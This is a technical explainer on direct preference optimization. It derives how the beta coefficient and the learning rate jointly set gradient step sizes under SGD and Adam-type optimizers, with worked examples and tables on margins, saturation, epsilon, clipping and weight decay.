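# How beta and the learning rate interact when tuning direct preference optimization

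## Beta, the learning rate and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model on human comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores under that reward model. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss computed directly on the comparisons.

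Running DPO requires choosing a coefficient, beta (β), in the loss and a learning rate (η) for the optimizer. In practice their effects overlap, although they are usually described as separate choices, with beta setting how far the model may move and the learning rate setting how fast. The amount of overlap depends a good deal on the optimizer.

### Preference pairs and the reference model

DPO trains on preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, a response that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. The judge can be a person or another language model. In a toy example from *DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for the DPO code in the open-source library TRL, the prompt is "The sky is", the preferred response is "blue." and the rejected response is "green." Real responses are much longer, often hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

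DPO also needs a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO training. This is usually the checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Training normally starts from the same weights, so the two models are identical at the first step. DPO measures all later changes relative to the reference model.

### The objective behind DPO

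DPO starts from the objective that RLHF already used. Write π for the model in training, π_ref for the reference model, x for a prompt, y for a response and r(x, y) for the reward of that response. RLHF looks for the model that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses sampled from the trained model, and it equals zero when the two distributions are identical. Beta sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

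This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Beta divides the reward inside the exponential, so it can have a large effect at the optimum. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal model makes the better one e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other at β = 0.5, and e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1.

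Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express the reward in terms of the optimal model. The reward equals β times the log-ratio of π* to π_ref, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They put this into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers one response to another is σ(reward difference). The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels the prompt-only term, which contains the constant Z(x) that can't be computed in practice for a real language model. The probability of each observed preference then depends only on β and the probabilities that the two models assign to the responses.

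### The loss and the margin

The DPO loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(βΔ)

The margin Δ records how much the trained model has raised the log-probability of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. With y_w for the preferred ("winning") response and y_l for the rejected ("losing") one,

Δ = [log π(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)] − [log π(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)]

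The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so it is negative and often large in magnitude.

Suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −42 to the preferred response and −40 to the rejected one, so the rejected response is more likely. After some training, the log-probabilities are −41 and −44. The preferred response has gained 1 and the rejected response has lost 4, so Δ = 1 − (−4) = 5. With β = 0.1, the scaled margin u = βΔ is 0.5, the sigmoid of u is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. With β = 0.5, the same model has a scaled margin of 2.5, a sigmoid value of 0.92 and a loss of 0.08. Before training, Δ was 0 and the loss was log 2 ≈ 0.69 at either beta.

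So the loss can differ sixfold between two runs whose models have moved the same distance on this pair. The "reward margin" that Hugging Face's trainer logs also can't be compared directly across values of beta, because it already includes beta. A logged value of 0.5 means Δ = 5 at β = 0.1 but Δ = 1 at β = 0.5.

Quite different changes to the model can produce the same growth in the margin. If the preferred response had fallen from −42 to −43 and the rejected one from −40 to −46, Δ would again be 5 and the loss would be the same, even though the preferred response had become less likely. This happens in real runs, and Lambert gives an example from a small Olmo model in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF.

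### The usual reading of beta

Most guidance on beta follows directly from the KL objective. Hugging Face tells users that a higher beta means less deviation from the reference model. Lambert teaches the same and adds that a small beta risks over-optimization. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) takes the same view, and its results are consistent with it. On 22,267 queries, standard DPO produced 1,595 confident hallucinations at β = 0.20 and 1,701 at β = 0.05. That increase is modest for a fourfold cut in beta, and a hallucination count is only an indirect sign of distance from the reference model.

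At the optimum of the DPO loss, a smaller beta goes with a larger movement from the reference model. Suppose many judges compare the same two responses and three-quarters of them prefer the first. Let Δ be the margin between the two responses, measured relative to the reference model. The average loss is lowest where σ(βΔ) = 0.75, which means βΔ = log 3 ≈ 1.1. Because the judges' preferences determine the product βΔ, the best margin is 2.2 at β = 0.5 and 11 at β = 0.1.

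Most real datasets contain one judgement per pair, or at most a few, so all the judgements for a pair can favor the same response. When they do, −log σ(βΔ) keeps falling as the margin Δ grows, and no finite margin minimizes it. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyzed a simplified case in which no response appears in two pairs and each response has its own free parameter. They proved that every global minimum then has an infinite margin, whatever the value of beta. They say beta can limit how quickly the optimizer approaches this degenerate solution, but can't change which solution it approaches.

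A language model shares its parameters across all responses, so the proof does not apply directly, though Fisch and colleagues argue that it nearly applies to models with billions of parameters and comparatively few pairs. Mathematics problems are a natural example because the preferred answer is correct and the rejected answer is wrong, so no disagreement keeps the margin finite. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies the argument to these problems.

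A more ordinary reason for caution is that training may stop before the model reaches the optimum. A DPO run usually makes a few passes over its data, and where the model ends up depends on the size and number of its steps as well as on where the optimum is. In the textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert writes that beta sets the KL distance explicitly, because DPO steps exactly to the solution that beta defines. That is fair for a run that reaches the solution. But a run of a thousand small updates may stop well short of it, and then it no longer follows mathematically that a smaller beta moves the model further. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, bases a critique of the KL interpretation of beta on runs like this.

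### How an optimizer takes a step

Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. The gradient is a list with one number for each parameter of the model, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The optimizer moves each parameter the opposite way:

new parameters = old parameters − η · gradient

The learning rate η is a setting that multiplies the gradient in each update. If one coordinate of the gradient is 0.2 and η is 10⁻⁶, the corresponding parameter moves by 2 × 10⁻⁷. The effective step size is the resulting change in the parameters, so it depends on both the learning rate and the gradient.

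Calculating the gradient over the whole dataset for every update would take too much compute, so the optimizer uses a small random selection of pairs, called a batch. Plain gradient descent on batches is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. One pass over the dataset is an epoch. With 64,000 pairs and batches of 64, an epoch has 1,000 updates.

The learning rate rarely stays constant through a run, so a quoted learning rate is normally the peak value. During warmup, the rate rises from zero to that peak, which guards against large steps in poor directions at the start. Rafailov and colleagues warmed up over 150 updates. Many recipes then lower the rate towards the end. Hugging Face's default has no warmup and lowers the rate linearly over the run.

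Gradient clipping limits the overall length of the gradient. With a limit of 1.0, Hugging Face's default, clipping scales a gradient of length 4 down to a quarter of its length without changing its direction, and leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged.

People usually train language models with an Adam-type optimizer, such as Adam, AdamW or RMSprop, rather than plain SGD. These optimizers divide each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's recent size. If every gradient in a run were ten times larger, SGD's steps would be ten times larger too, but an Adam-type optimizer's steps would barely change.

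### Usual values

Beta is usually between about 0.01 and 0.5, and 0.1 is the common starting point. Hugging Face and PyTorch both use 0.1 as the default, and PyTorch gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Thinking Machines' guide for users of its training service, also recommends starting at 0.1. These values assume the standard loss, which sums log-probabilities over tokens. Length-normalized DPO divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, which makes the margins far smaller, so its betas are on a different scale.

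Some runs fall well outside the range. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) trained on pairs that the model itself had judged and tried betas from 0.1 to 5. At β = 0.1, the model solved 5.06% of problems on the first attempt. The best configuration (β = 5, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and four epochs) reached 13.56%, which was still worse than supervised fine-tuning. The paper attributes the need for a high beta to noisy preference labels. That may well be right, but a fiftyfold increase in beta changes more than the strength of a KL constraint, as the gradient will show.

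For full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change, learning rates usually run from about 10⁻⁷ to a few times 10⁻⁶ with an Adam-type optimizer. Thinking Machines advises a lower rate for DPO than for supervised fine-tuning, and Lambert recalls that DPO caught on only after practitioners had found the right data and "surprisingly low learning rates". Adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained while the original weights stay frozen, use higher rates, and Hugging Face suggests around 10⁻⁵.

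### Sweeps and grids

People find good settings mostly by trying several. A one-dimensional sweep varies one setting and holds the others fixed. Rafailov and colleagues swept beta this way on a task of writing positive film reviews, using values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. A joint grid covers combinations of settings, so three betas and three learning rates take nine runs instead of the three needed to sweep beta alone. With a large model, the extra runs take a lot of compute, which is the main reason one-dimensional sweeps are popular.

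The saving has a cost, which an invented grid of win rates (the percentage of comparisons that a model's responses win against a fixed opponent) makes visible:

| Learning rate | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 51 | 54 | 57 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 55 | 59 | 56 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 60 | 57 | 52 |

Each row is a one-dimensional sweep of beta. An experimenter who fixed the learning rate at 2 × 10⁻⁷ would report that a high beta works best and might credit the stronger constraint. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, the same experimenter would report that a low beta works best, even with no mistakes in either set of runs. If real grids look like this one, a sweep of beta alone mostly shows which beta suits the learning rate already chosen. If the same beta is best at every learning rate, sweeping beta alone is enough.

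Standard descriptions of beta do not settle whether raising it should move the model more or less. Hugging Face's documentation describes beta in one place as the strength of the preference signal, which suggests more movement, and in another as a limit on deviation from the reference model, which suggests less. Lambert's lecture likewise describes beta as setting the KL constraint on one slide and as scaling the step on another. These descriptions leave the effect of changing beta alone unclear, yet doing so is common. The original DPO experiments used β = 0.1 by default and β = 0.5 for summarization, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ in both cases.

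## How beta enters the size of a gradient step

Under plain SGD, raising beta makes the model learn faster at the start of training and stop learning at a smaller margin. Both effects follow from the same derivative. This section assumes SGD because Adam-type optimizers cancel most of the change in speed.

### The gradient with respect to the margin

The loss for one pair is −log σ(u), where u = βΔ. The derivative of σ(u) is σ(u)σ(−u), so the derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u). Each unit of Δ changes u by β, and the chain rule therefore adds a factor of β:

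d loss / dΔ = −β · σ(−βΔ)

The minus sign means that the loss falls as the margin grows. The size of the gradient is β, which stays fixed for the whole run, times the saturation factor σ(−βΔ). If we interpret the model as a Bradley–Terry model, the saturation factor is the probability it assigns to the judge having preferred the rejected response. This factor falls towards 0 as the pair's margin grows and rises towards 1 as the margin becomes very negative.

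Before training, Δ is 0 for every pair and the saturation factor is one half, so the gradient has size exactly β/2.

The optimizer changes parameters, not margins, so one more application of the chain rule is necessary:

gradient of the loss = −β · σ(−βΔ) · ∇Δ

Here ∇Δ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters. The reference model is frozen, so ∇Δ is the gradient of log π(y_w | x) minus the gradient of log π(y_l | x), and it does not contain beta. Two runs that start from the same checkpoint and draw the same first batch have the same ∇Δ for every pair. Their first SGD steps point in the same direction and have lengths proportional to ηβ, so cutting beta tenfold and raising the learning rate tenfold leaves the first step unchanged.

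Kruzhilov tested whether the gradient is proportional to beta, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. Across betas from 0.0005 to 0.01, the average gradient at the first logged step, divided by beta, was constant to within about 2%.

Gradient clipping can remove β's effect on step size even under SGD. In the same setup, the batch average of ∇Δ had a length of roughly 250 at the start. The loss gradient would have length 12.5 at β = 0.1 and 1.25 at β = 0.01. A clipping limit of 1.0 would reduce both to length 1, so the first steps would be the same size at the same learning rate.

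### Two betas compared

The size of the gradient, β · σ(−βΔ), at four margins:

| Margin Δ | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0045 |
| 31 | 0.0043 | 0.0042 |
| 60 | 0.00025 | 0.0035 |

At the start of training, when the margin is zero, a beta of 0.1 gives ten times the gradient of a beta of 0.01. At a margin of 20 the ratio is less than three, and near 31 the two gradients are equal. At 60, the smaller beta gives about fourteen times the gradient of the larger one. The smaller beta's gradient has fallen by only about 29% from its starting value, because a margin of 60 multiplied by a beta of 0.01 is a scaled margin of just 0.6.

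Lowering the log-probability of each token in a 300-token rejected response by about 0.1 is enough to produce a margin of 31.

### How the margin grows during training

When SGD trains on a single pair, one step changes the parameters by ηβσ(−βΔ)∇Δ. To a first approximation, the margin Δ then grows by the dot product of that change with ∇Δ, which is ηβσ(−βΔ)g², where g is the length of ∇Δ. The g is squared because a larger g makes the step longer and also increases how much the margin changes per unit of step length.

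If g² stays constant and t counts steps as a continuous quantity, the margin follows

dΔ/dt = ηβ g² σ(−βΔ)

Multiplying both sides by β gives the equation for the scaled margin:

du/dt = ηβ² g² σ(−u)

Starting from u = 0, the solution is

u + eᵘ − 1 = ηβ² g² t

Suppose ηg² = 1 and both betas use the same learning rate. The run at β = 0.1 reaches a margin of 20 after about 840 steps, while the run at β = 0.01 takes about 4,200. The order reverses for a margin of 60, which takes about 40,800 steps at β = 0.1 and 14,200 at β = 0.01. The two runs have equal margins of about 46 after about 10,500 steps. This is well past the point where their gradients are equal, because the smaller-beta run's margin is still far behind at that point.

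So at a fixed learning rate, whether lowering beta moves the model more or less depends on how long the run lasts. At least as measured by the margin, lowering beta would leave the model closer to the reference model after 1,000 steps but farther from it after 100,000.

### Two ways to match the learning rate

An experimenter who changes beta can compensate by changing the learning rate, but has to choose what to hold constant. The equations suggest either ηβ or ηβ². The table shows the constant-g² solution for a run at β = 0.1 with ηg² = 1, and for three runs at β = 0.01.

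| Run | Learning rate | Margin gained in the first step | Margin after 1,000 steps | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | η | 0.05 | 22 | 0.11 |
| β = 0.01, same rate | η | 0.005 | 4.9 | 0.67 |
| β = 0.01, equal ηβ | 10η | 0.05 | 44 | 0.50 |
| β = 0.01, equal ηβ² | 100η | 0.5 | 218 | 0.11 |

With equal ηβ, the runs take the same first step, and their margins grow at nearly the same rate until the larger-beta run begins to saturate. After that, the smaller-beta run's margin grows faster, and at 1,000 steps it is twice as large. This agrees with the usual teaching that a smaller beta lets the model move further. But the smaller-beta run's loss is much higher, because its scaled margin is smaller.

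With equal ηβ², the scaled margin u follows the same path in both runs, and so does the loss. The unscaled margins differ at every step by the ratio of the betas, which is ten here. Matching ηβ² also makes the first step ten times as long as in the original run, and a step that long may well be unstable.

If two runs use different betas, no choice of constant learning rates makes the margin Δ follow the same path in both. That would require ηβσ(−βΔ) to be equal in the two runs at every value of Δ, but it can be equal at only one.

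The two matchings can look alike late in training. In the constant-g² solution, if ηβ is equal and beta differs by a factor of two, the scaled margins settle about 0.7 apart (the natural log of 2). Both losses are close to zero by then, so the curves nearly meet on a plot even though they differed earlier.

### When g² is not constant

g² changes during real training. Kruzhilov estimated g from the logged gradients of two SGD runs on HelpSteer3. Over the first epoch, g rose from 261 to about 360 at β = 0.0025 and from 242 to about 370 at β = 0.075, so g² roughly doubled in both runs. These estimates are rough because they use gradients averaged over a batch, in which the contributions of different pairs partly cancel, and one average margin for all pairs.

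A batch also contains many pairs, and a step taken for one pair moves the margins of the others. For a batch of B pairs, the margin of pair k changes in one step by approximately

(ηβ / B) · Σᵢ σ(−βΔᵢ) · (∇Δₖ · ∇Δᵢ)

Learning one pair raises another pair's margin if their margin gradients point in similar directions, and lowers it if they point in opposite directions. The result about first steps still holds, since every saturation factor is one half at the start. Equal ηβ² still gives equal loss curves as long as all the dot products between margin gradients stay constant.

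The best test of that condition comes from image and text classifiers. In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) studied networks whose outputs are multiplied by a coefficient β before the softmax, the function that turns them into class probabilities. The algebra is the same as in DPO. When they plotted learning curves against ηβ²t, runs with different betas coincided early in training and then separated, starting with those with the smallest betas. This makes sense because a smaller beta needs a larger change in the network's outputs to reach the same scaled value, so the parameters move further and the dot products change more.

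Agarwala and colleagues then searched for the best learning rate at each beta, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. The best rate scaled as 1/β, not 1/β². They interpret this rate as roughly the highest that avoids instability. The result suggests keeping ηβ constant as beta changes, as a starting point when tuning DPO with SGD. This is only an analogy, because their networks learned from random weights, while DPO adjusts a model that already works.

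### Beta changes which pairs matter

The saturation factor differs from pair to pair, so beta also affects how much weight each pair gets in a batch. For example, one pair might have a margin of −20, meaning training has moved the model the wrong way on it, and another a margin of 40. At β = 0.1 their saturation factors are 0.88 and 0.018, so the first pair gets 49 times the weight of the second. At β = 0.01 the factors are 0.55 and 0.40, so it gets only 1.4 times the weight.

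The learning rate can't undo beta's effect on the direction of the step. It multiplies every pair's contribution by the same number, so for a given model it changes only the step's length. If the dot products between margin gradients stay constant, two runs with equal ηβ² give the pairs the same weights at the same point in training, but only because the smaller-beta run has much larger margins by then.

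Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ξ-DPO* that calling beta a scaling factor is incomplete for SimPO, a length-normalized loss with no reference model, because a larger beta strengthens the gradient on misordered pairs and nearly removes it on pairs that the model already separates well. If we ignore SimPO's target-margin term, a pair whose length-normalized log-probabilities differ by 0.5 in the right direction has a gradient of size 0.38 at β = 5 and 0.067 at β = 10. If they differ by 0.5 in the wrong direction, the gradient grows from 4.6 to 9.9.

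In DPO every margin starts at zero, so all pairs have equal weight at first and beta affects the weighting only once the margins spread out. Its effect on the weighting should therefore be small in a short run, or in any run where most scaled margins stay well below 1. In SimPO the weights differ from the first step, because SimPO doesn't subtract the reference model's log-probabilities.

Fan and colleagues use the reweighting to explain an earlier finding that small betas suit datasets whose paired responses are close in reward, and large betas suit those with wide gaps. They argue that a small beta lets many similar pairs contribute about equally, while a large one concentrates training on the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. This explanation is plausible, but changing only beta can also change the speed of learning, so comparing betas this way does not isolate the effect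 of the weighting.

Some weighting seems useful. Rafailov and colleagues designed the saturation factor to emphasize pairs that the model orders wrongly, and reported that a version of the method without it could make the language model degenerate. As beta approaches zero, the saturation factor approaches one half whatever the pair's margin. Raising the learning rate to compensate for a very small beta restores the speed of training but not the weighting, so the result is close to the version without weights.

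### Other losses with the same multiplier

The multiplier does not depend on the sigmoid. Suppose a judge's comparisons contain random noise, and let F(z) be the probability that the noise is less than z. The probability of the observed preference is then F(βΔ), the loss is −log F(βΔ), and the chain rule gives

d loss / dΔ = −β · F′(βΔ) / F(βΔ)

Setting F = σ recovers DPO. Kruzhilov shows that the factor of β appears for any smooth, strictly increasing F of this kind. With Gaussian noise, for example, the gradient starts at about 0.8β, 1.6 times its size in DPO. It also keeps growing as a pair becomes more misordered, whereas the DPO gradient levels off at β.

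In this derivation, beta also depends on how noisy the judges are. If λ is the coefficient on the KL penalty and s is the scale of the judges' noise, then β = λ/s. A high beta can therefore result from a strong penalty or from consistent judges, and the preference data alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider family of losses of the form f(βΔ), where f is convex, including the hinge and squared losses. The gradient with respect to Δ is βf′(βΔ), so beta multiplies the gradient whenever beta appears in the loss only as part of the product βΔ. Losses that use beta differently, such as the original form of IPO, need a separate calculation.

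Tang and colleagues also expand these losses around Δ = 0. For one DPO pair the expansion is

loss ≈ log 2 − (β/2)Δ + (β²/8)Δ²

The term in Δ rewards a larger margin, with a strength proportional to β. The term in Δ² penalizes movement away from the reference model in either direction, with a strength proportional to β². Raising beta tenfold makes the reward ten times stronger and the penalty a hundred times stronger, so the penalty grows tenfold relative to the reward. This reconciles Hugging Face's two descriptions of beta, as a signal strength and as a limit on deviation. The expansion holds only while βΔ is small. The full DPO gradient fades at large margins, but it never pushes a pair's margin back towards zero.

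### From step size to model quality

These equations show the direction and scaling of beta's effect on the margin, but not which beta produces the better model. Agarwala and colleagues state that their analysis does not predict the best beta or learning rate, and their experiments suggest that a general prediction would be difficult. On CIFAR-10, adding batch normalization (layers that rescale a network's internal signals) raised the best beta about a thousandfold, from about 0.01 to about 10.

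The margin in DPO also differs from the KL divergence because it is measured on the fixed responses in the dataset, while the KL divergence is an average over responses that the trained model generates. Tang and colleagues constructed a simple example in which the dataset-based penalty has low points far from the reference model, so an optimizer could reduce the penalty without reducing the KL divergence. In their language-model runs with a squared loss, the two quantities moved together when beta was large but were much less closely related when beta was small and the margins grew quickly. The margin is therefore least reliable as a guide to the KL divergence in the runs that move furthest from the reference model.

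## What Adam-type optimizers change

A tenfold cut in beta makes the first step ten times shorter under SGD but leaves it almost unchanged under an Adam-type optimizer. Nearly all published DPO runs use an optimizer of this type, usually AdamW, so the SGD result applies directly to few of them. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop for the original experiments, and *OPTune* (2024) used it for a later DPO recipe. Beta still affects the speed of learning under AdamW, but mostly later in the run, once pairs begin to saturate.

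### Adam's update

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter. If g is the current gradient for that parameter, the averages follow

m ← ρ1 · m + (1 − ρ1) · g

v ← ρ2 · v + (1 − ρ2) · g²

So m averages recent gradients and v averages their squares. Both start at zero, which makes them too small at first, and Adam corrects for this by dividing them by 1 − ρ1ᵗ and 1 − ρ2ᵗ at step t. With the corrected values, the parameter changes by

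−η · m / (√v + ε)

The constant ε prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba (2014) suggested ρ1 = 0.9, ρ2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸ in *Adam*, and PyTorch's *AdamW* uses these values by default.

If a parameter's gradient is 0.2 at every step, m and √v are both 0.2 and the parameter moves by η. A constant gradient of 0.002 also moves it by η. If the gradient alternates between 0.2 and −0.2, m stays close to zero and the parameter hardly moves. Kingma and Ba call m/√v a signal-to-noise ratio for this reason.

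Each step therefore moves any parameter by at most roughly the learning rate. The main exception is a parameter whose gradient was zero at every earlier step, which can move by about 3.2 times the learning rate at the default decay rates. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses Adam with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. At that rate, a thousand steps can move a parameter by at most about 5 × 10⁻⁴, whatever the value of beta.

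### Why beta cancels

Every DPO gradient can be written as βh. For a single pair, h is −σ(−βΔ)∇Δ, and for a batch it is the average of that quantity over the pairs. Since beta is constant during a run, it factors out of both running averages. The average gradient is β times the average of h, and the average squared gradient is β² times the average of h². The step becomes

−η · βm / (β√v + ε) = −η · m / (√v + ε/β)

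where m and v are now the running averages of h and h². Kruzhilov derives this form for DPO. Kingma and Ba had already shown that any constant multiplier on the gradient cancels when ε is zero.

Beta remains only in the term ε/β and in the saturation factor inside h. At the first step every saturation factor is one half, so h is the same at every beta, and beta can affect the update only through ε/β.

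Basic RMSprop uses the current gradient in place of m and doesn't correct for v starting at zero, but beta cancels in the same way. The missing correction makes the early steps larger. With a decay rate of 0.99, v is 1% of the squared gradient after one step, so each parameter would move by 10η, whatever the beta. A learning-rate warmup reduces this effect.

Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by beta, which removes the multiplier under SGD. If the derivation above is right, the change should make very little difference under AdamW at ordinary betas, apart from its effect on gradient clipping.

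### How small beta must be before ε matters

The two terms in the denominator are equal when beta is

β_crit = ε / √v

Compared with ε = 0, a nonzero ε multiplies the step by 1/(1 + β_crit/β), which halves it at this threshold. Far above the threshold, the step does not depend on beta through ε. Far below it, the step is proportional to beta, as under SGD.

Kruzhilov estimated the threshold from the logs of two training runs that used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common adapter that adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. LoRA left 33 million trainable parameters for Qwen3-4B and 13 million, or about 0.5% of the total, for Mamba-2 2.7B, a language model that isn't a transformer.

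The trainer logs the length of the whole gradient. Dividing that length by beta and by the square root of the number of trainable parameters gives the root-mean-square size of h, which stands in for √v. With ε at its default of 10⁻⁸, the estimates were:

| Model and dataset | β_crit near the start | β_crit at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 2.7B, HH-RLHF | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Qwen3-4B, UltraFeedback | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ |

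At β = 0.01, ε multiplies the step by 1/(1 + 0.000065) under the larger Qwen3-4B estimate, shortening it by about 0.0065%. Under the larger Mamba-2 estimate, ε shortens the step by about 0.11%. Both reductions are too small to detect in a training run. For Qwen3-4B, beta would have to fall to about 6 × 10⁻⁶ before ε shortened the step by a tenth. Kruzhilov's AdamW runs at betas of 10⁻⁶ and below did stay close to the reference model, but those betas are at least ten thousand times smaller than the usual ones.

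The initial thresholds differ by a factor of 17 mainly because h was much longer for Qwen3-4B (89) than for Mamba-2 (3.4). But Qwen3-4B's gradient was spread over more trainable parameters, which offset part of the difference.

Both thresholds fell because the gradients grew during training. That may not happen at ordinary betas, where saturation shrinks h. If the saturation factor fell from 0.5 to 0.01 and v had time to adjust, the Qwen3-4B threshold would rise fiftyfold to about 3 × 10⁻⁵, but the loss at β = 0.01 would still be only 0.3%.

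These figures apply to a parameter whose gradient equals the root mean square, but many parameters have smaller gradients. In Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback logs, the root-mean-square gradient was about four times the mean absolute gradient. A parameter with a gradient of mean size would have a threshold about four times higher, and the effect would still be negligible at β = 0.01. A parameter whose gradient was a thousandth of the root mean square would lose about 6% of its step.

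The estimates also come only from LoRA runs. Full fine-tuning of a 4-billion-parameter model would spread the gradient over about 120 times as many parameters. If the length of h stayed at 89, the threshold would rise elevenfold to 7 × 10⁻⁶, and the loss at β = 0.01 would be 0.07%. The real figure could well be lower, because training more parameters usually makes the whole gradient longer.

### When ε is larger or in a different place

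The threshold is proportional to ε. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the initial Qwen3-4B threshold would be 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, so the step would shrink by about 6% at β = 0.01 and 0.6% at β = 0.1. Raising ε that far for numerical stability would bring back a small part of the SGD multiplier.

A similar problem has occurred outside DPO. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) trained networks that separate a language model's internal activity into features. Averaging over large batches made the gradients so small that Adam's steps began to depend on the scale of the loss. Lowering ε to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ fixed the problem in many of the runs, and the largest runs used an even lower value.

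Gradients also tend to shrink as networks get wider, so a fixed ε can matter in a large enough model. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) proposes Adam-atan2, an optimizer that replaces the division with an arctangent function and removes ε. *Don't be lazy* (2025) instead scales ε down with the width and depth of the network.

The position of ε can substantially change the step size. PyTorch adds ε after the square root of v, while *Don't be lazy* writes it under the root, as √(v + ε), where it can be large relative to the squared gradient. With ε = 10⁻⁸ under the root, a parameter with a gradient of root-mean-square size in the Qwen3-4B run would lose about 16% of its step at β = 0.01 and 85% at β = 0.001. Anyone using a custom optimizer should check where it adds ε before relying on the cancellation.

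### Gradient clipping

Gradient clipping can prevent beta from canceling exactly, even when ε is negligible. It acts on the raw gradient, βh, before Adam computes its averages, so beta partly determines which batches are clipped.

In the UltraFeedback run, h had a length of 89 at the start, so the raw gradient would have length 8.9 at β = 0.1 and 0.89 at β = 0.01. The common clipping limit of 1.0 would shorten the gradient at β = 0.1 but not at β = 0.01. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) used this limit with β = 0.3, where clipping is even more likely.

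Adam mostly cancels the shortening that clipping causes under SGD, because a run in which clipping halves every gradient has both m and √v halved. What remains is a change in how much each batch counts. Take two batches for which h has lengths 50 and 200:

| Beta | Raw gradient lengths | Lengths after clipping at 1.0 | Relative weight of the longer gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 and 20 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
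| 0.01 | 0.5 and 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 and 0.2 | 0.05 and 0.2 | 4 |

At the smallest beta, a batch with unusually large gradients has four times as much influence on m, Adam's running average of gradients, as any other batch, but at the largest beta it has no more than the others. A high beta can therefore make training less sensitive to outlier batches because of gradient clipping, which is unrelated to the KL constraint. Raising the clipping limit in proportion to beta would remove this effect.

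Kruzhilov points out that clipping also makes gradients smaller, which raises the threshold for ε. But a gradient of length 1 spread over 33 million parameters still has a root-mean-square size of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, about 17,000 times the default ε.

### Weight decay

AdamW differs from Adam in its treatment of weight decay, a pull on every parameter towards zero. If λ is the decay coefficient and θ the parameter, AdamW's change is

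−η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λθ

In AdamW's decoupled weight decay, the decay term does not pass through the gradient, so it contains no beta. Beta still cancels from the gradient term, so changing it neither rescales the initial update nor alters the balance between its two terms. Changing the learning rate doesn't alter that balance either, because η multiplies both terms.

An older method of weight decay adds λθ to the gradient before Adam computes m and v, so the gradient becomes βh + λθ and beta no longer factors out. *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) describes both algorithms. If λ = 0.01 and a parameter is 0.02, the decay term is 0.0002. In the Qwen3-4B run, the root-mean-square size of βh at the start would be about 0.0015 at β = 0.1, several times the decay term. At β = 0.01 it would be about 0.00015, smaller than the decay term. Sweeping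 beta with this optimizer would therefore also change the relative strength of weight decay.

Decoupled weight decay has little effect in a typical DPO run. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used a fairly high learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a decay coefficient of 0.05. With those settings, decay would shrink a weight by 0.1% over a thousand steps at the peak rate. With LoRA, decay acts on the adapter, so it weakly pulls the model back towards its frozen weights. This pull is the same at every beta.

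### The coupling that remains

With ε negligible, beta can still affect the step through the saturation factor in h. Let c be the growth of the margin per step, divided by the learning rate. Early in training c does not depend on beta, because every saturation factor is close to one half. While c stays roughly constant, after t steps

Δ ≈ ηct

u = βΔ ≈ ηβct

With Adam-type optimizers, the margin grows at a rate proportional to η and independent of β, and the scaled margin grows at a rate proportional to ηβ. Saturation depends on the scaled margin, so the number of steps before pairs saturate is proportional to 1/(ηβ). With SGD, it is proportional to 1/(ηβ²), because the margin's growth rate is also proportional to β.

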